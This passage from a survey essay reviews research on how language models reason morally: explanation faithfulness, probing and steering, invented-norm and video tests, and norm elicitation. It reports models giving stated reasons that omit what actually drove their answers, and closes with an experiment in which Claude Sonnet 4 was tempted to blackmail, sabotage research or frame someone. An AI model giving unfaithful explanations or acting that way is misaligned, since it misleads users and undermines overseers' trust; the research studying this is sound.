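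A mismatch between a model's reasons and its choice would be better evidence. Reasons and choices were strongly associated overall, but some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, often gave high-stage reasons for choices that the researchers linked to Stages 3 and 4. However, Kohlberg's stages describe reasons, not choices. People at any stage can argue for or against stealing the drug, so it is unclear how a choice alone could belong to a stage.

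### Testing whether a reason produced the answer

A better test of faithfulness is to change something in the question and see whether the explanation mentions it. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues added hidden cues that pushed models towards particular answers, and found that the models could follow a cue while giving a different explanation. Suppose a question about reading a flatmate's letters mentions in passing that a famous professor thinks this is fine. If the remark changes the model's verdict but the explanation covers only the flatmate's safety, the explanation has left out what changed the verdict.

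In 2025 Chen and colleagues found the same problem in reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. In *Lie to Me* (2026), 12 openly available reasoning models acknowledged hints between 40% and 90% of the time, depending on the model. The models mentioned the hints in about 88% of their written thinking but only about 29% of their final answers. A user who sees only the answer will therefore often miss the influence of a hint that the model mentioned in its thinking.

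Hidden cues are harder to use in ethics because fewer details are plainly irrelevant. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models blamed narrators more when they condemned themselves, and that self-justification tended to backfire. An admission of guilt can be evidence, so a model that responds to one has not necessarily made a mistake.

Other tests check the stated reasons directly. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) describes one in which researchers insert a consideration that changes the model's answer and check whether the explanation reflects it. Researchers can also supply a fact that the model said was missing. If a model rejects a job applicant for lacking a licence, and still rejects the same applicant with one, the licence was not decisive. Or they can ask a model to edit a text so that its own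 answer would change, which it can do reliably only if it has some idea of what the answer depends on. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), these edits worked about 12 percentage points more often with each doubling in model size.

Hidden cues now fool the newest models less often, which leaves less for the older tests to measure. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, instead tested whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. Their measure is

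gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If an observer correctly predicts 80% of a model's answers without its explanations and 85% with them, the gain is 0.05 ÷ 0.20, or 25%, meaning that the explanations removed a quarter of the observer's errors.

The gains for 18 models ranged from 11% to 37% when other language models were the observers. The average gain was 43% on questions about diabetes and 6% on dilemmas from the Moral Machine, the lowest of the seven subjects tested. An explanation may list the number of victims, their ages and whether they were crossing legally without showing how the model will weigh them against each other in the next case.

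In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, and explained that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. The victims' sex seems to have determined the choice, though GPT-5.2 cited only a neutral principle. Each model answered each question only once, so chance could account for a single reversal. But for every model, between 5% and 15% of explanations across all subjects led all five observers to the wrong prediction.

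Mayne and colleagues also replaced models' explanations with ones that unrelated models had written for the same answers. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 36% with the models' own explanations and 32% with the substitutes. The models' own explanations seemed to contain some information about the models that the substitutes lacked, but most of the benefit came from having any plausible reason for the answer. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), which included human observers, also found that explanations helped.

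In another experiment, for *MoReBench*, Chiu and colleagues used 30 dilemmas for which experts had written arguments on both sides, and replaced a model's own thinking with one of these arguments. Three models changed their original choice 81% to 92% of the time when the argument opposed it, and 1% to 10% of the time when the argument supported it. Written reasoning can therefore affect a model's moral choice, not just justify it afterward. But an argument for an action also indicates which conclusion to reach, and the models may have copied that conclusion without weighing the reasons. Reversing the reasons while keeping the conclusion the same would help to separate these possibilities.

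### Moral concepts inside the network

Researchers can also study the activity inside a model's network instead of relying on what the model writes. In probing, they test whether they can read a concept from this activity. In steering, they change the activity and see whether the model's answers change.

The researchers behind *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* prepared about 200 short scenarios for each of five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They also included breaches of convention for comparison. To find a direction for care, they calculated

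v = average activity for care scenarios − average activity for other scenarios

They then took Reddit posts that people had labelled as being about care, and checked whether the network's activity lay further along v for these posts than for others. This test was positive for all five concerns in all seven models that had only been pretrained. Learning to predict text was therefore enough to produce separate traces of several moral concerns. Earlier researchers had looked in BERT only for a single direction from wrong to right. Post-training strengthened some of the traces and weakened others. Some were faint to begin with, and in the weakest cases the direction may have picked the labelled post out of a pair only slightly more than 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

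The researchers steered each model by adding a multiple of v to its activity as it answered a moral questionnaire. For 68 of the 70 combinations of five concerns and 14 models, the answers moved steadily in the expected direction as the multiple grew. This is better evidence than probing alone that the models use these concepts. But the questionnaire measures general moral attitudes. Making a model endorse statements about care more strongly does not show that its concept of care determines whether it judges a particular lie to be a kindness or a betrayal.

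Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, studied how reasons change while a model works through a case. Three models reasoned about 1,200 scenarios in four steps. For each step, another model divided 100 points among five moral theories according to how much the step drew on each. The leading theory changed from one step to the next 55% to 58% of the time. However, it averaged only about 24 to 29 points, when an even split would give each theory 20, so a slight change of emphasis could change which theory led. In a smaller experiment with six models, using several theories also seemed to help. Average accuracy was 61% when models reasoned in steps and could mix theories, and 53% when they had to keep to one.

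Huang and colleagues could partly read the mix of theories from the activity of two models, Llama and Qwen. Steering the models towards more consistent reasoning slightly strengthened the link between consistency and accuracy in Qwen but removed it in Llama. Some of this may be due to compression, because only the steered models were compressed. The parts of the network where the theories were easiest to read were not the parts where steering seemed likely to have the most effect.

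### Tacit knowledge in Davies's sense

The philosopher Martin Davies proposed in 1990 that a system can know a rule tacitly. This requires less than storing the rule explicitly but more than behaving as the rule says. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, explains Davies's three conditions with questions about landmarks:

- The system's inputs and outputs have meanings, as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "Paris" do.
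- A common internal cause produces the answers to questions that share a meaning. A network that had memorised each question about the Eiffel Tower separately would fail this condition, even if it always answered "Paris".
- Questions that share a meaning also share some internal feature, which sets off the common cause.

Davies thought that typical neural networks failed the last condition because they represent a word differently in different contexts. For example, the pattern of activity for "coffee" differs slightly between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that the patterns need not be identical. In a language model, phrases with similar meanings have embeddings close together, and this may be enough to start the same process.

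Budding's main evidence comes from a 2022 experiment by Meng and colleagues, who changed one association inside a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model usually gave the new location when they reworded the question, and most unrelated facts stayed the same. If the model had memorised each wording separately, the edit should have changed only one answer. Budding regards the evidence as preliminary. Some edits did not carry over to new wordings, and others affected unrelated facts. Later researchers found that edits in other parts of the network worked about as well, so it is uncertain where the common cause of the answers lies.

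The experiment was about facts, but a similar one could test moral judgements. Researchers would look for whatever in a model makes it judge harm more severely when the harm is a means to an end than when it is a side effect. They would then alter it and check whether the model's verdicts changed in every case of that kind and nowhere else. Some of the tools already exist. *CounterMoral* (2026), which follows the work on editing facts, is a benchmark for editing models' moral judgements.

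Success in this experiment would show that a model had learned a moral rule and not just a large collection of verdicts. It would not show that the model was unable to state the rule, because Davies's account concerns the causes of behaviour, not what someone can put into words. The account is also about knowledge of rules, so if McDowell is right that kindness does not follow a rule, the experiment might never detect kindness, even in a model that judged kindly.

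### Whether the fault is worse in a machine

People often cannot explain their moral judgements either, as the trolley studies showed, but we don't conclude that they are unfit to make them. Critics therefore need to explain why the same failure should count more against a machine.

One argument, about accountability, is that people harmed by a decision deserve reasons they can dispute. Machidon and colleagues want models to offer moral grounds that people can inspect and contest. Unlike a person, a model that judges badly cannot apologise, pay compensation or lose a job, so someone else has to answer for its decisions. That is difficult if nobody knows why the model made them.

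People do not always have to give reasons for serious decisions. Judges usually do, but juries in English and American criminal trials do not. Juries have other safeguards: several people with different backgrounds decide together, they decide only one case, and a higher court can overturn a conviction. A single model may decide millions of cases, and a panel of leading models would be less diverse than a jury because they tend to choose the same principles. Unexplained judgement is therefore a more serious fault in a model that decides who gets a hospital bed than in a juror. It matters much less in a chatbot that advises on a wedding speech, because the user can ignore the advice.

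Accountability also requires the explanation to be faithful. Someone could refute GPT-5.2's principle about active measures without addressing what seems to have decided the case. Readers are unlikely to notice this mismatch. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that people who read models' moral reasoning detected omissions less reliably than contradictions, and that their trust depended more on whether they agreed with the verdict than on whether they had found an error. A convincing but unfaithful reason may be worse than none, because it can stop people from looking further.

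The other argument, from Passamonti's *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024), is that people cannot understand moral knowledge that a machine has learned from data, and so cannot know how the machine will behave in new situations. In Passamonti's example, a military drone is about to strike an air base when civilians gather nearby. The drone might calculate forever without reaching a new decision, and so carry out the strike by default. The argument relies on Alan Turing's proof that no method can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will finish.

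Turing's proof does not rule out a guarantee that a particular program will halt. Engineers could give the drone a time limit and have it abort the strike when time runs out. A standard language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, and developers can cap the number of tokens. Passamonti also assumes that a human operator would always reach a decision, which is not obvious.

Even without the proof, a model with a good record may still go wrong on new cases where a person would not. A faithful explanation would help. If the chatbot really recommended honesty because of the friend's job, users could expect different advice when no job was at stake. Written reasoning may also give some warning that a verdict is unstable. Huang and colleagues tried to argue models out of their judgements, and succeeded 88% of the time when the models' reasoning had switched between theories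 and 68% when it had stayed with one. However, that result comes from only 40 pieces of reasoning, and the gain of 6% on moral dilemmas suggests that explanations do little to help people predict what a model will do.

Testing can partly make up for this. Researchers can give a model the same dilemma a thousand times and change one detail each time, while a person would get tired and remember the earlier versions. They could discover the effect of the victims' sex this way, without asking the model for a reason. But they can test only the details they think of changing, and an honest explanation might include one they hadn't thought of.

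## Tests on norms that text does not supply

A chatbot that gives sound advice about a wedding speech may have read thousands of discussions of white lies. Changing the details of the case can show what the advice depends on, but not whether the model could have given it without that reading. To test that, researchers need tasks on which reading gives little direct help, such as applying a norm invented after the model's training ended, or judging a situation shown in a picture or video instead of described in words. These tests bear most directly on the critics' claim, because a model that passes them cannot just be repeating what it read.

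### A group with an invented rule

Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, tested whether a model could join a group by working out a rule that nobody had told it. The group was two copies of GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, and the newcomer was Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with only 4 billion weights. All three discussed hard multiple-choice questions, and the newcomer answered more of them correctly when it could read the others' reasoning.

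The group had a rule about how to write, such as including a lightning-bolt emoji or replacing "and" with the made-up word "drendal". In each round of discussion, the newcomer sent a message, and the group members shared their reasoning if it followed the rule but replied only "No response" if it didn't. People often enforce norms this way, by silence or avoidance, without saying what went wrong. The newcomer went through 50 questions under each rule, at first mostly watching the others and later mostly taking part.

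Ten of the 48 rules used made-up words, and the researchers adapted the other 38 from a test of how well models follow instructions. Some of these 38, such as starting with a greeting, are hardly new to a language model, but the newcomer could not have learned from any training text which rule this group enforced.

One version of the newcomer rarely followed the rule, even though it had a record of its last ten discussions, including the replies it had received. It answered fewer than 30% of the questions correctly. A version that used Claude Sonnet, a much larger model from Anthropic, also mostly failed.

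Wynn and colleagues then added what they call normative modules, which edit the newcomer's message before it goes out and can use a different model to do so. They tried four designs:

- Direct Edit rewrites the message to match past conversations, without stating any rule.
- Infer + Edit writes down the rule in a sentence or two, then edits the message to fit it.
- Contrastive compares the group's messages with newcomer messages that got no useful reply.
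- Theory of Mind estimates what each group member believes the rule to be.

The modules helped, but unevenly. Direct Edit did best, following the rule 61% of the time on average. Infer + Edit followed it 63% of the time with Gemma 4 31B, the largest model in the detailed comparison, but only 12% with GPT-5 Nano and 6% with Qwen3 8B, both small models. Results also depended on the kind of rule.

| Kind of rule | Example | How often the newcomer followed it |
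|---|---|---|
| Insert something once | Include a tick symbol | 61% |
| Use a word a minimum number of times | "correct" at least twice | 42% |
| Replace a word | "plok" for "therefore" | 30% |
| Use something an exact number of times | "true" exactly twice | 17% |

Difficulty does not easily explain some of the differences. When the rule was to begin with the made-up word "gramblix", Direct Edit with Qwen3 8B followed it 62% of the time, but only 2% when the word was "zorbax".

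The gap between Direct Edit and Infer + Edit is the most interesting result for the debate about tacit knowledge. With the two smaller models, Infer + Edit, which had to put the rule into words, nearly always failed, while Direct Edit, which only imitated examples, did much better. These models could pick up a pattern from text without being able to state it, as people do with the grammar of their own language.

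The comparison with memory alone is less fair. The modules' prompts either mentioned a hidden norm or asked for a message that matched the group's way of communicating. The prompt for the newcomer with only a memory did not mention a rule. Its instructions were to find constructive ways to restart the dialogue if others would not engage, which would lead most people to try politeness before emojis. The modules may have helped partly because their prompts indicated there was something to look for.

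### Copying habits that are not rules

In another experiment, individual group members had habits that the group did not enforce. In one case, the rule was to include a lightning bolt, but members also used a star symbol and the words "side" and "velmish". The Theory of Mind module correctly identified the lightning bolt, but then inferred that every response had to contain all four items.

This was typical. Models that followed the real rule more closely also copied the habits more, and many copied the habits more often than they followed the rule. Modules that took into account which messages had received no useful reply copied the habits somewhat less.

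Psychologists call this over-imitation, and children do it too. Copying everything is sensible when the extra features carry no penalty, because a message with all four features is certain to be accepted. But a newcomer that always does this never learns which feature matters. It could find the rule in at most three messages by leaving out one feature at a time and seeing whether the others still answered. The modules had no instruction to experiment like this.

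Wynn and colleagues therefore set up a test in which copying would leave the newcomer little room for its answer. They limited its messages to 200 words, told it about the limit, and gave group members long-winded habits such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet. Accuracy and rule-following both fell steeply, by more than half when the modules used Gemma 4 31B. The researchers conclude that the models went on copying. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because they report only accuracy and rule-following for this test, not how often the models copied. The sonnets may also have lowered both scores by making the real rule harder to spot.

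Wynn and colleagues cite a study in which preschoolers copied fewer pointless actions when copying had a material cost. That study used a very different task from the experiment with invented rules, which had no human participants. Many adults might also fail to notice that "true" has to appear exactly twice.

Over-imitation would be a serious fault in moral learning. A trainee nurse may see experienced colleagues wash their hands before touching patients and joke about the patients afterwards. A trainee who learned both as standard practice would have missed the difference between a duty and a bad habit.

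However, the invented rules concern wording, and leaving out an emoji harms nobody. Most moral norms, like the one about queues, have a purpose that helps a learner work out the exceptions, but "drendal" has none. Arbitrary rules may therefore be harder to learn than moral ones in this respect, though they are easier to check. The experiment is a better model of learning conventions, such as a dress code, than of learning moral distinctions, such as when a white lie becomes a betrayal.

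The models were also small. Results depended heavily on which model was used inside the modules. Gemma 4 31B followed the rules 69% of the time on average, and the other two about 35%. The leading models of 2026 might do better still, but Claude Sonnet failed with memory alone, which suggests that size is not enough when nothing prompts the model to look for a rule.

### Moral ratings of photographs

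Comparing a photograph with its caption is another way to limit what a model can get from words. *Visual moral inference and communication* (Zhu, Ramezani and Xu, 2025) used a database of 2,941 photographs that about 2,000 people had rated. The raters scored each photograph's content from 1 to 5 for how blameworthy or praiseworthy it was, and judged how closely it related to each of five moral concerns, including care and fairness. For example, they linked a photograph of a soldier hugging a child strongly to care.

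The database had no captions, so the researchers generated them with Microsoft's Azure AI. They turned the captions and photographs into embeddings, or lists of numbers, mostly with CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images paired with text. For each kind of embedding, they fitted a formula that predicted people's ratings from a weighted sum of these numbers. They used 80% of the photographs to find the weights and tested each formula on the rest.

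They scored the predictions by variance explained, or R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) ÷ (sum of squared differences from the average rating)

Suppose four photographs have ratings of 1, 2, 4 and 5. The average is 3, and the squared differences from it are 4, 1, 1 and 4, which add up to 10. A formula that predicts 2, 2, 4 and 4 has squared errors of 1, 0, 0 and 1, which add up to 2. Its R² is 1 − 2/10, so it explains 80% of the variance. A formula that always predicted the average would have an R² of zero.

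| What the formula used | Variance explained, averaged over the six ratings |
|---|---|
| The caption's words, ignoring their order | 37.7% |
| The caption's embedding | 43.3% |
| The photograph's embedding, without colour | 58.6% |
| The photograph's embedding, in colour | 62.7% |
| The embeddings of photograph and caption together | 63.2% |

The photographs clearly contained morally relevant information that was missing from the captions, and the captions added almost nothing to the photographs. Surprisingly, a formula that used only which words appeared in a caption, ignoring their order and context, did nearly as well as the best caption model. The captions therefore seem to have conveyed mainly what was in the picture, such as a soldier or an explosion.

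Zhu and colleagues conclude that models which rely only on captions cannot reliably predict how people will rate such images. That is true of these captions, but they were short and written by a machine. The caption "A soldier hugging a child", for example, leaves out the child's expression and whether the soldier's rifle is still raised. A second captioning program, from Google, refused to describe some of the sensitive images, which are probably among the most important for a moral test. Research on reporting bias found that people also leave a lot out of captions unless asked for it.

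Researchers could test language more fairly by asking people to describe each photograph in as much detail as they could, then asking other people to rate the descriptions without seeing the photographs. If those ratings matched the original ones, words would be enough to convey what mattered to the ratings.

The study compares how much information a photograph and a short caption contain about a single case. It does not compare learning morality from text with learning it from pictures, because every formula learned its weights from human ratings and CLIP had learned to interpret pictures with the help of text. A model could learn a great deal about care and cruelty from books and still misjudge what a photograph shows if the caption left out the important detail.

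### Choosing what to do in a video

*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used 1,077 short first-person videos to test whether models could judge what to do next in real situations. In one, a hiking partner is stuck in mud. Stepping straight in might leave both people stuck, so the best choice is to get to dry ground before helping.

Each of the 1,853 questions offered four actions and a "none" option. A language model wrote the wrong answers by changing details of the situation and proposing an action that would suit the changed version. For example, it is right to keep a dog on a lead beside a road, but someone with a tiny dog in a muddy field might carry it, and a blind person should follow a guide dog. Each of these actions is reasonable in some situation, so a model has to identify which situation it is in.

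People chose both the right action and the right justification 92.4% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 53.7%, while always choosing the same option would score 25.3%. The researchers also gave some models only the questions, or the questions with a written description of the scene.

| Model | Question only | Written description | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.7% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
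| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 12.2% | 14.7% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.2% | 30.7% | 45.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 16.1% | 36.5% | not tested |
| o3-mini | 15.0% | 41.5% | not tested |

The scores in the first column are low partly because the researchers removed questions that a model could answer without seeing the video. They regard the second column as proof of a fundamental limitation of language, since even o3-mini, a model built for reasoning, did worse with descriptions than the best models did with video.

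o3-mini's results point the other way. Gemini 1.5 Flash, which wrote the descriptions, scored 41.7% when it watched the videos itself, while o3-mini, a better reasoner, scored 41.5% from the descriptions alone. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash did badly with the same descriptions, so much of their difficulty must have been in using the information rather than getting it.

Rezaei and colleagues also examined the models' written reasoning on 100 questions. They attributed more than 70% of the errors to mistakes about norms, such as choosing an unsuitable action or giving the wrong norm priority, and fewer than 25% to misperceiving the scene. These two kinds of error are not always easy to separate. In one example, Gemini 1.5 Pro mistook a scene for a leg-press exercise and chose to help with the lift, which would have been reasonable in a gym. The analysis also relies on the models' stated reasoning,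 which often leaves out what influenced their answers.

*Act2See* (2026) gives some reason to think that perception matters too. It describes a model with 8 billion weights trained to retrieve or generate extra video frames while reasoning. This model did better on EgoNormia than the one it was trained from, though the training may have improved its reasoning as well as its perception.

The human score also calls for caution. A question entered the test only if two people agreed on the best answer, and the researchers discarded most of the original examples, so high agreement among people was built in. All the annotators lived in the United States. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) report in *NoRA* that reviewers often disagreed with the test's answers, usually because the answers gave too little weight to safety and coordination. For a video of someone mowing a lawn, EgoNormia's answer was to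 rake up the clippings, but the reviewers thought the person should carry on mowing.

### Newer tests of the same ability

The newest models in the original EgoNormia results date from 2025, but *EgoGapBench* (2026) reports a later trial that used 543 of the test's questions and added one extra option to each. When the extra option was an action from an unrelated video, GPT-4o answered 57.5% of the questions correctly. When it was an action visible in the same video, accuracy fell to 42.4%, and GPT-4o chose the extra option 35% of the time. A Gemini model's accuracy fell from 62.6% to 32.4%. These models seem to have tended to choose actions shown in the video, whether or not those actions were right for them to take.

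For *NoRA*, Li and colleagues removed the list of options. They gave twelve models video clips of about five seconds and asked them to suggest what to do next, with the visible facts and reasons that supported each suggestion. Human annotators had written reference answers for 190 clips. GPT-5.2 scored highest, at 0.385 on a scale from 0 to 1. Models were usually better at identifying relevant facts than at listing the reasonable actions.

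These scores do not mean that the models behaved badly. Three people each suggested one action for 30 of the clips, and their suggestions scored only 0.257 on average against the reference answers. The models' chosen actions scored between 0.28 and 0.39 across all 190 clips. Li and colleagues stress that the comparison is not controlled, but it suggests that the scoring misses many reasonable answers, and it does not show that people are better at this task.

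*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models follow a norm when nobody mentions it. The models received an ordinary goal and a view of a simulated scene, then planned a series of actions. For example, a model might have to reach a place across a road, which it could do by using the crossing or by walking through the traffic. The 550 scenes also covered queues, private rooms, interruptions, shared objects and dirty dishes.

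GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro achieved the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. They never washed used dishes or returned shared objects unless something prompted them to. When the researchers stated the norm, the models followed it in 63.8% of trials.

Zhao and colleagues then tried different kinds of help with Gemini 3 Pro.

| Extra information for Gemini 3 Pro | Achieved the goal | Followed the norm |
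|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 21.6% |
| Five general norms retrieved from a database | 83.6% | 24.5% |
| A broad category, such as traffic rules | 78.9% | 43.5% |
| A description of the relevant facts in the scene | 67.5% | 67.1% |
| The rule itself | 74.9% | 70.4% |

The description did not mention any norm or say what to do, yet it worked almost as well as stating the rule. Gemini must already have learned most of these norms but needed help to recognize that they applied. However, the people who wrote the descriptions had already picked out the relevant facts, which is a large part of moral perception. The retrieved norms may have been less useful because nobody checked whether they suited the scene. In EgoNormia, examples from similar scenes raised GPT-4o's score from 39.8% to 49.2%, while randomly chosen examples raised it only to 41.3%.

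Some of the failures may reflect how the models interpreted the task. A robot asked to fetch a cup might reasonably leave the washing-up to someone else, and a planner that follows instructions closely may still have learned that people should wash their dishes. This explanation fits walking through traffic less well. Zhao and colleagues report no scores for people, and the scenes leave out much of what a person would notice in a real kitchen or street.

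### What these tests can say about the critics' claims

The tests with invented rules are the most relevant evidence for the claim that some moral knowledge is absent from text, because the newcomer could not have read which rule applied. But the newcomer had to work out the rule from a few conversations, without any training on it. Its failures show that training on text had not given these models a reliable ability to learn a new group's norms, which people need whenever they move house or change jobs. The failures leave open whether a model could learn the same norms from a large written record of the group.

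The videos and simulated scenes are weaker evidence about norms missing from text, since people have written plenty about queues, crossings and dirty dishes. They are better evidence about knowledge that text contains only as a pattern. Gemini could supply the right norm from a description that did not state it, so it had learned to connect facts with conduct. We do not know whether it learned this from stories, explicit rules or post-training. The photograph study is not evidence on this question, because its formulas were trained on people's moral ratings.

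None of the experiments tests whether morality is too complex to write down as rules. Each of the 48 invented rules fits in a sentence, and Zhao and colleagues had to specify what counted as following each norm before they could score it. EgoNormia comes closest, because its answers depend on conflicts between norms in particular situations, but it does not try to find rules that predict those answers.

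A better experiment would give an invented group a moral norm. Members might accept kind lies to guests but resent them from one another, and show their resentment only by becoming less willing to talk. The researchers could then give the same conversations to models and to people, and see which learned when to tell the truth.

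## Methods for adding the missing knowledge

If nobody has written down a group's norm about kind lies, a model has to learn it from something other than existing text. People in the group could state the norm when asked, show it in what they do, or react when the model gets it wrong, and each of these would give the model new information. Other methods only reorganise the information in its training text, which can make that information more useful but cannot add to it.

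### Asking people to write norms down

The simplest remedy is to ask people for the norms they usually leave unsaid. Forbes, Hwang and colleagues did this on a large scale in *Social Chemistry 101* (2020), and their collection later supplied most of Delphi's training data. They showed paid workers 104,000 one-sentence situations from Reddit posts, the "Dear Abby" advice column and short everyday stories. For each situation, a worker wrote one to five rules of thumb, as if explaining good behaviour to a five-year-old. Each rule had to include a judgement of an action and make sense on its own, for example "It is rude to run a blender at 5am".

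Workers then labelled the 292,000 rules along 12 dimensions. They estimated how many people would agree with a rule, how much social pressure people feel about the action, and whether it is legal. They also marked which person in the situation the rule was for.

Having workers write rules brings in norms that people follow but rarely mention, so it suits what Collins calls relational knowledge. But workers can only write what they can put into words, and the instructions narrowed this further. For a situation about not tipping a cashier last Tuesday, "It's rude to be cheap" was too vague under the guidelines, and a rule about last Tuesday was too specific. An acceptable rule was "It's usually OK not to tip cashiers in retail or grocery stores". The word "usually" stands in for all the exceptions, which people find hardest to state.

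The rules also leave conflicts unresolved. For "Punching a friend who stole from me", the example rules include "It is unacceptable to injure a person" and "It is OK to want to take revenge". Both seem reasonable, but neither helps someone decide how to treat the friend.

Forbes and colleagues trained several models to write rules for new situations, and people rated the relevance of the results from 1 to 3.

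| Where the rule came from | Average relevance |
|---|---|
| Picked at random from the collection | 1.25 |
| GPT-2 XL, trained only on the collection | 1.37 |
| Copied from the most similar training situation | 2.00 |
| GPT-2 XL, pretrained on ordinary text first | 2.53 |
| T5, also pretrained | 2.78 |

Without pretraining, GPT-2 XL did little better than chance, partly because it also had to learn English from the collection. The comparison therefore does not isolate moral knowledge, but it suggests that written norms can supplement ordinary text but not replace it.

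The collection is limited to English-speaking North America, and most of its rules have only one set of labels. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) describes 400 of the rules as having labels from 50 people each. A model could learn the extent of disagreement only for rules like these.

Workers can also label cases without writing any rule, which lets them pass on distinctions they cannot state, like the one between Ned and Oscar. These labels therefore convey tacit knowledge better than rules do, though they still depend on how someone has described the case.

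### Drawing out what a model already knows

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* describes a method that uses no human verdicts at all. The researchers started with four models that had been through pretraining but not post-training. They used an algorithm called Internal Coherence Maximization, which looks for the set of labels that fit together best according to the model. In simplified form, it tries to maximise

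Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, the other cases and their labels) − a penalty for contradictions

where xᵢ is a case, yᵢ is the label proposed for it, and p is the probability the model gives that label. Suppose the current labels call mocking a stammer wrong but mocking a limp fine. Each label then makes the other harder to predict, which lowers the total. The search begins with a few random labels, changes or adds one at a time, and repairs any contradictions. It usually keeps a change only if the total rises, but sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck.

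For every model, the labels matched human labels on at least 81% of a sample of 2,024 statements from Delphi's training data. The post-trained chat versions of the same models matched them less often when asked directly. On everyday cases from the ETHICS dataset, accuracy rose from 67% to 96% for Mistral-7B and from 65% to 86% for Llama-3.1-8B.

The gains were much smaller on the utilitarian part of ETHICS, where Mistral-7B went from 49% to 60%. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of weighing consequences for different people, but the task is only to choose the more pleasant of two events. In one pair, a game of hide-and-seek either makes a little brother giggle or tires him out enough to nap without whining. People may prefer different outcomes, and making the labels consistent would not reveal which one the annotators preferred.

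The method exposes moral knowledge but does not add any, because it uses no human verdicts. This makes it good evidence about what models learn from text, since these models had no post-training with human raters from which the knowledge could have come. However, both datasets had been public for years, so the pretraining data may have included some of the answers. The researchers also wrote the statements that the models had to label true or false, and the wording of those statements indicated what kind of judgement was needed.

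Consistent labels can also be wrong. If a model were trained on slaveholders' writings, its most consistent labels might defend slavery. The method did reduce prejudice on the Delphi project's human-rights test, cutting errors from about 12% to 4%, perhaps because modern writing affirms equal rights more consistently than it denies them. But if a community's norm never appeared in the training text, the search could only fill the gap with norms from elsewhere.

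### Extracting what experts leave unsaid

People who are good at something often describe it badly. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tested whether a model could produce a better description by studying what experts do. The experts were maths tutors for primary-school children. The study used 700 short conversations that ended with a pupil's mistake, such as answering 99 when asked for 6 × 9 + 2, each paired with one reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert.

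The researchers gave GPT-4o 320 of these conversations and had it write a guide to how the experts decide what to say. They compared this guide with a three-step guide that an earlier team had developed by interviewing four expert tutors. They also had GPT-4o write a guide without giving it any conversations.

In the first study, GPT-4o used each guide to reply to pupils in 122 new conversations. In the second, 456 people who had never tutored maths wrote replies, most of them using a guide. GPT-4o scored all the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring. It also scored the replies in the first study for how human they sounded.

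| Guide | Gain in GPT-4o's score over having no guide | How far novices scored below experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.84 |
| From interviews with experts | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| By GPT-4o, without conversations | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| By GPT-4o, from conversations | 0.72 | −0.09 |

The guide based on what the experts did beat the one based on what they said, and novices who used it scored slightly higher than the experts. The third row helps show how much of this was new information. GPT-4o could write a guide about as good as the interview-based one from its training alone. Reading the conversations raised the scores of its own replies by about 0.3 points and those of the novices' replies by nearly 0.6.

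Replies written with the guide based on conversations were clearly more caring than those written with the interview-based guide, but not clearly more useful. One step in the new guide was to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and around 60% of the novices who used the guide opened with something like "Good try". This advice is not very mysterious, and tutors could surely have mentioned it if asked. When Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o general teaching tips from two college websites instead, its overall scores were about as good, although its replies were less useful.

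The model seems to have recovered knowledge that the experts had not thought to state, which is a weaker result than recovering knowledge they could not state. The study did not measure whether pupils learned more. Eight experienced tutors rated some of the replies, and their ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.79 for caring but only 0.54 for usefulness. A weaker model, Claude 3 Haiku, extracted a guide that did worse than the experts' own.

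The result may carry over to morals in part. Responding kindly to a child's mistake takes tact, and the extracted guide helped most with tact. But choosing moral experts brings back the circularity in Dreyfus and Dreyfus's account, whereas people can usually agree on who is a good maths tutor. The method also produces a written guide, so if McDowell is right that no code captures what a kind person knows, the guide will omit some of that knowledge. A model could instead learn directly from the experts' replies, as the small models did when they imitated an invented norm better than they could state it.

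A direct test could use records of hospice nurses' conversations with families, if the families gave permission. One model would learn from these conversations and another from the nurses' written advice. Other nurses and relatives would then judge both models' replies without knowing which model wrote each one.

### Training on reasons

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models. The previous one was a list of standalone principles, whereas the new one explains why Claude should behave in certain ways. The company argues that models need to understand the reasons to use good judgement in situations the rules don't cover. It accepts that firm rules sometimes have advantages, such as making a model more predictable.

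Later experiments at the company support the idea. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in situations that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The model misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of proper behaviour in similar situations reduced this only to 15%. When the examples also included the ethical reasons for behaving properly, the rate fell to about 3%.

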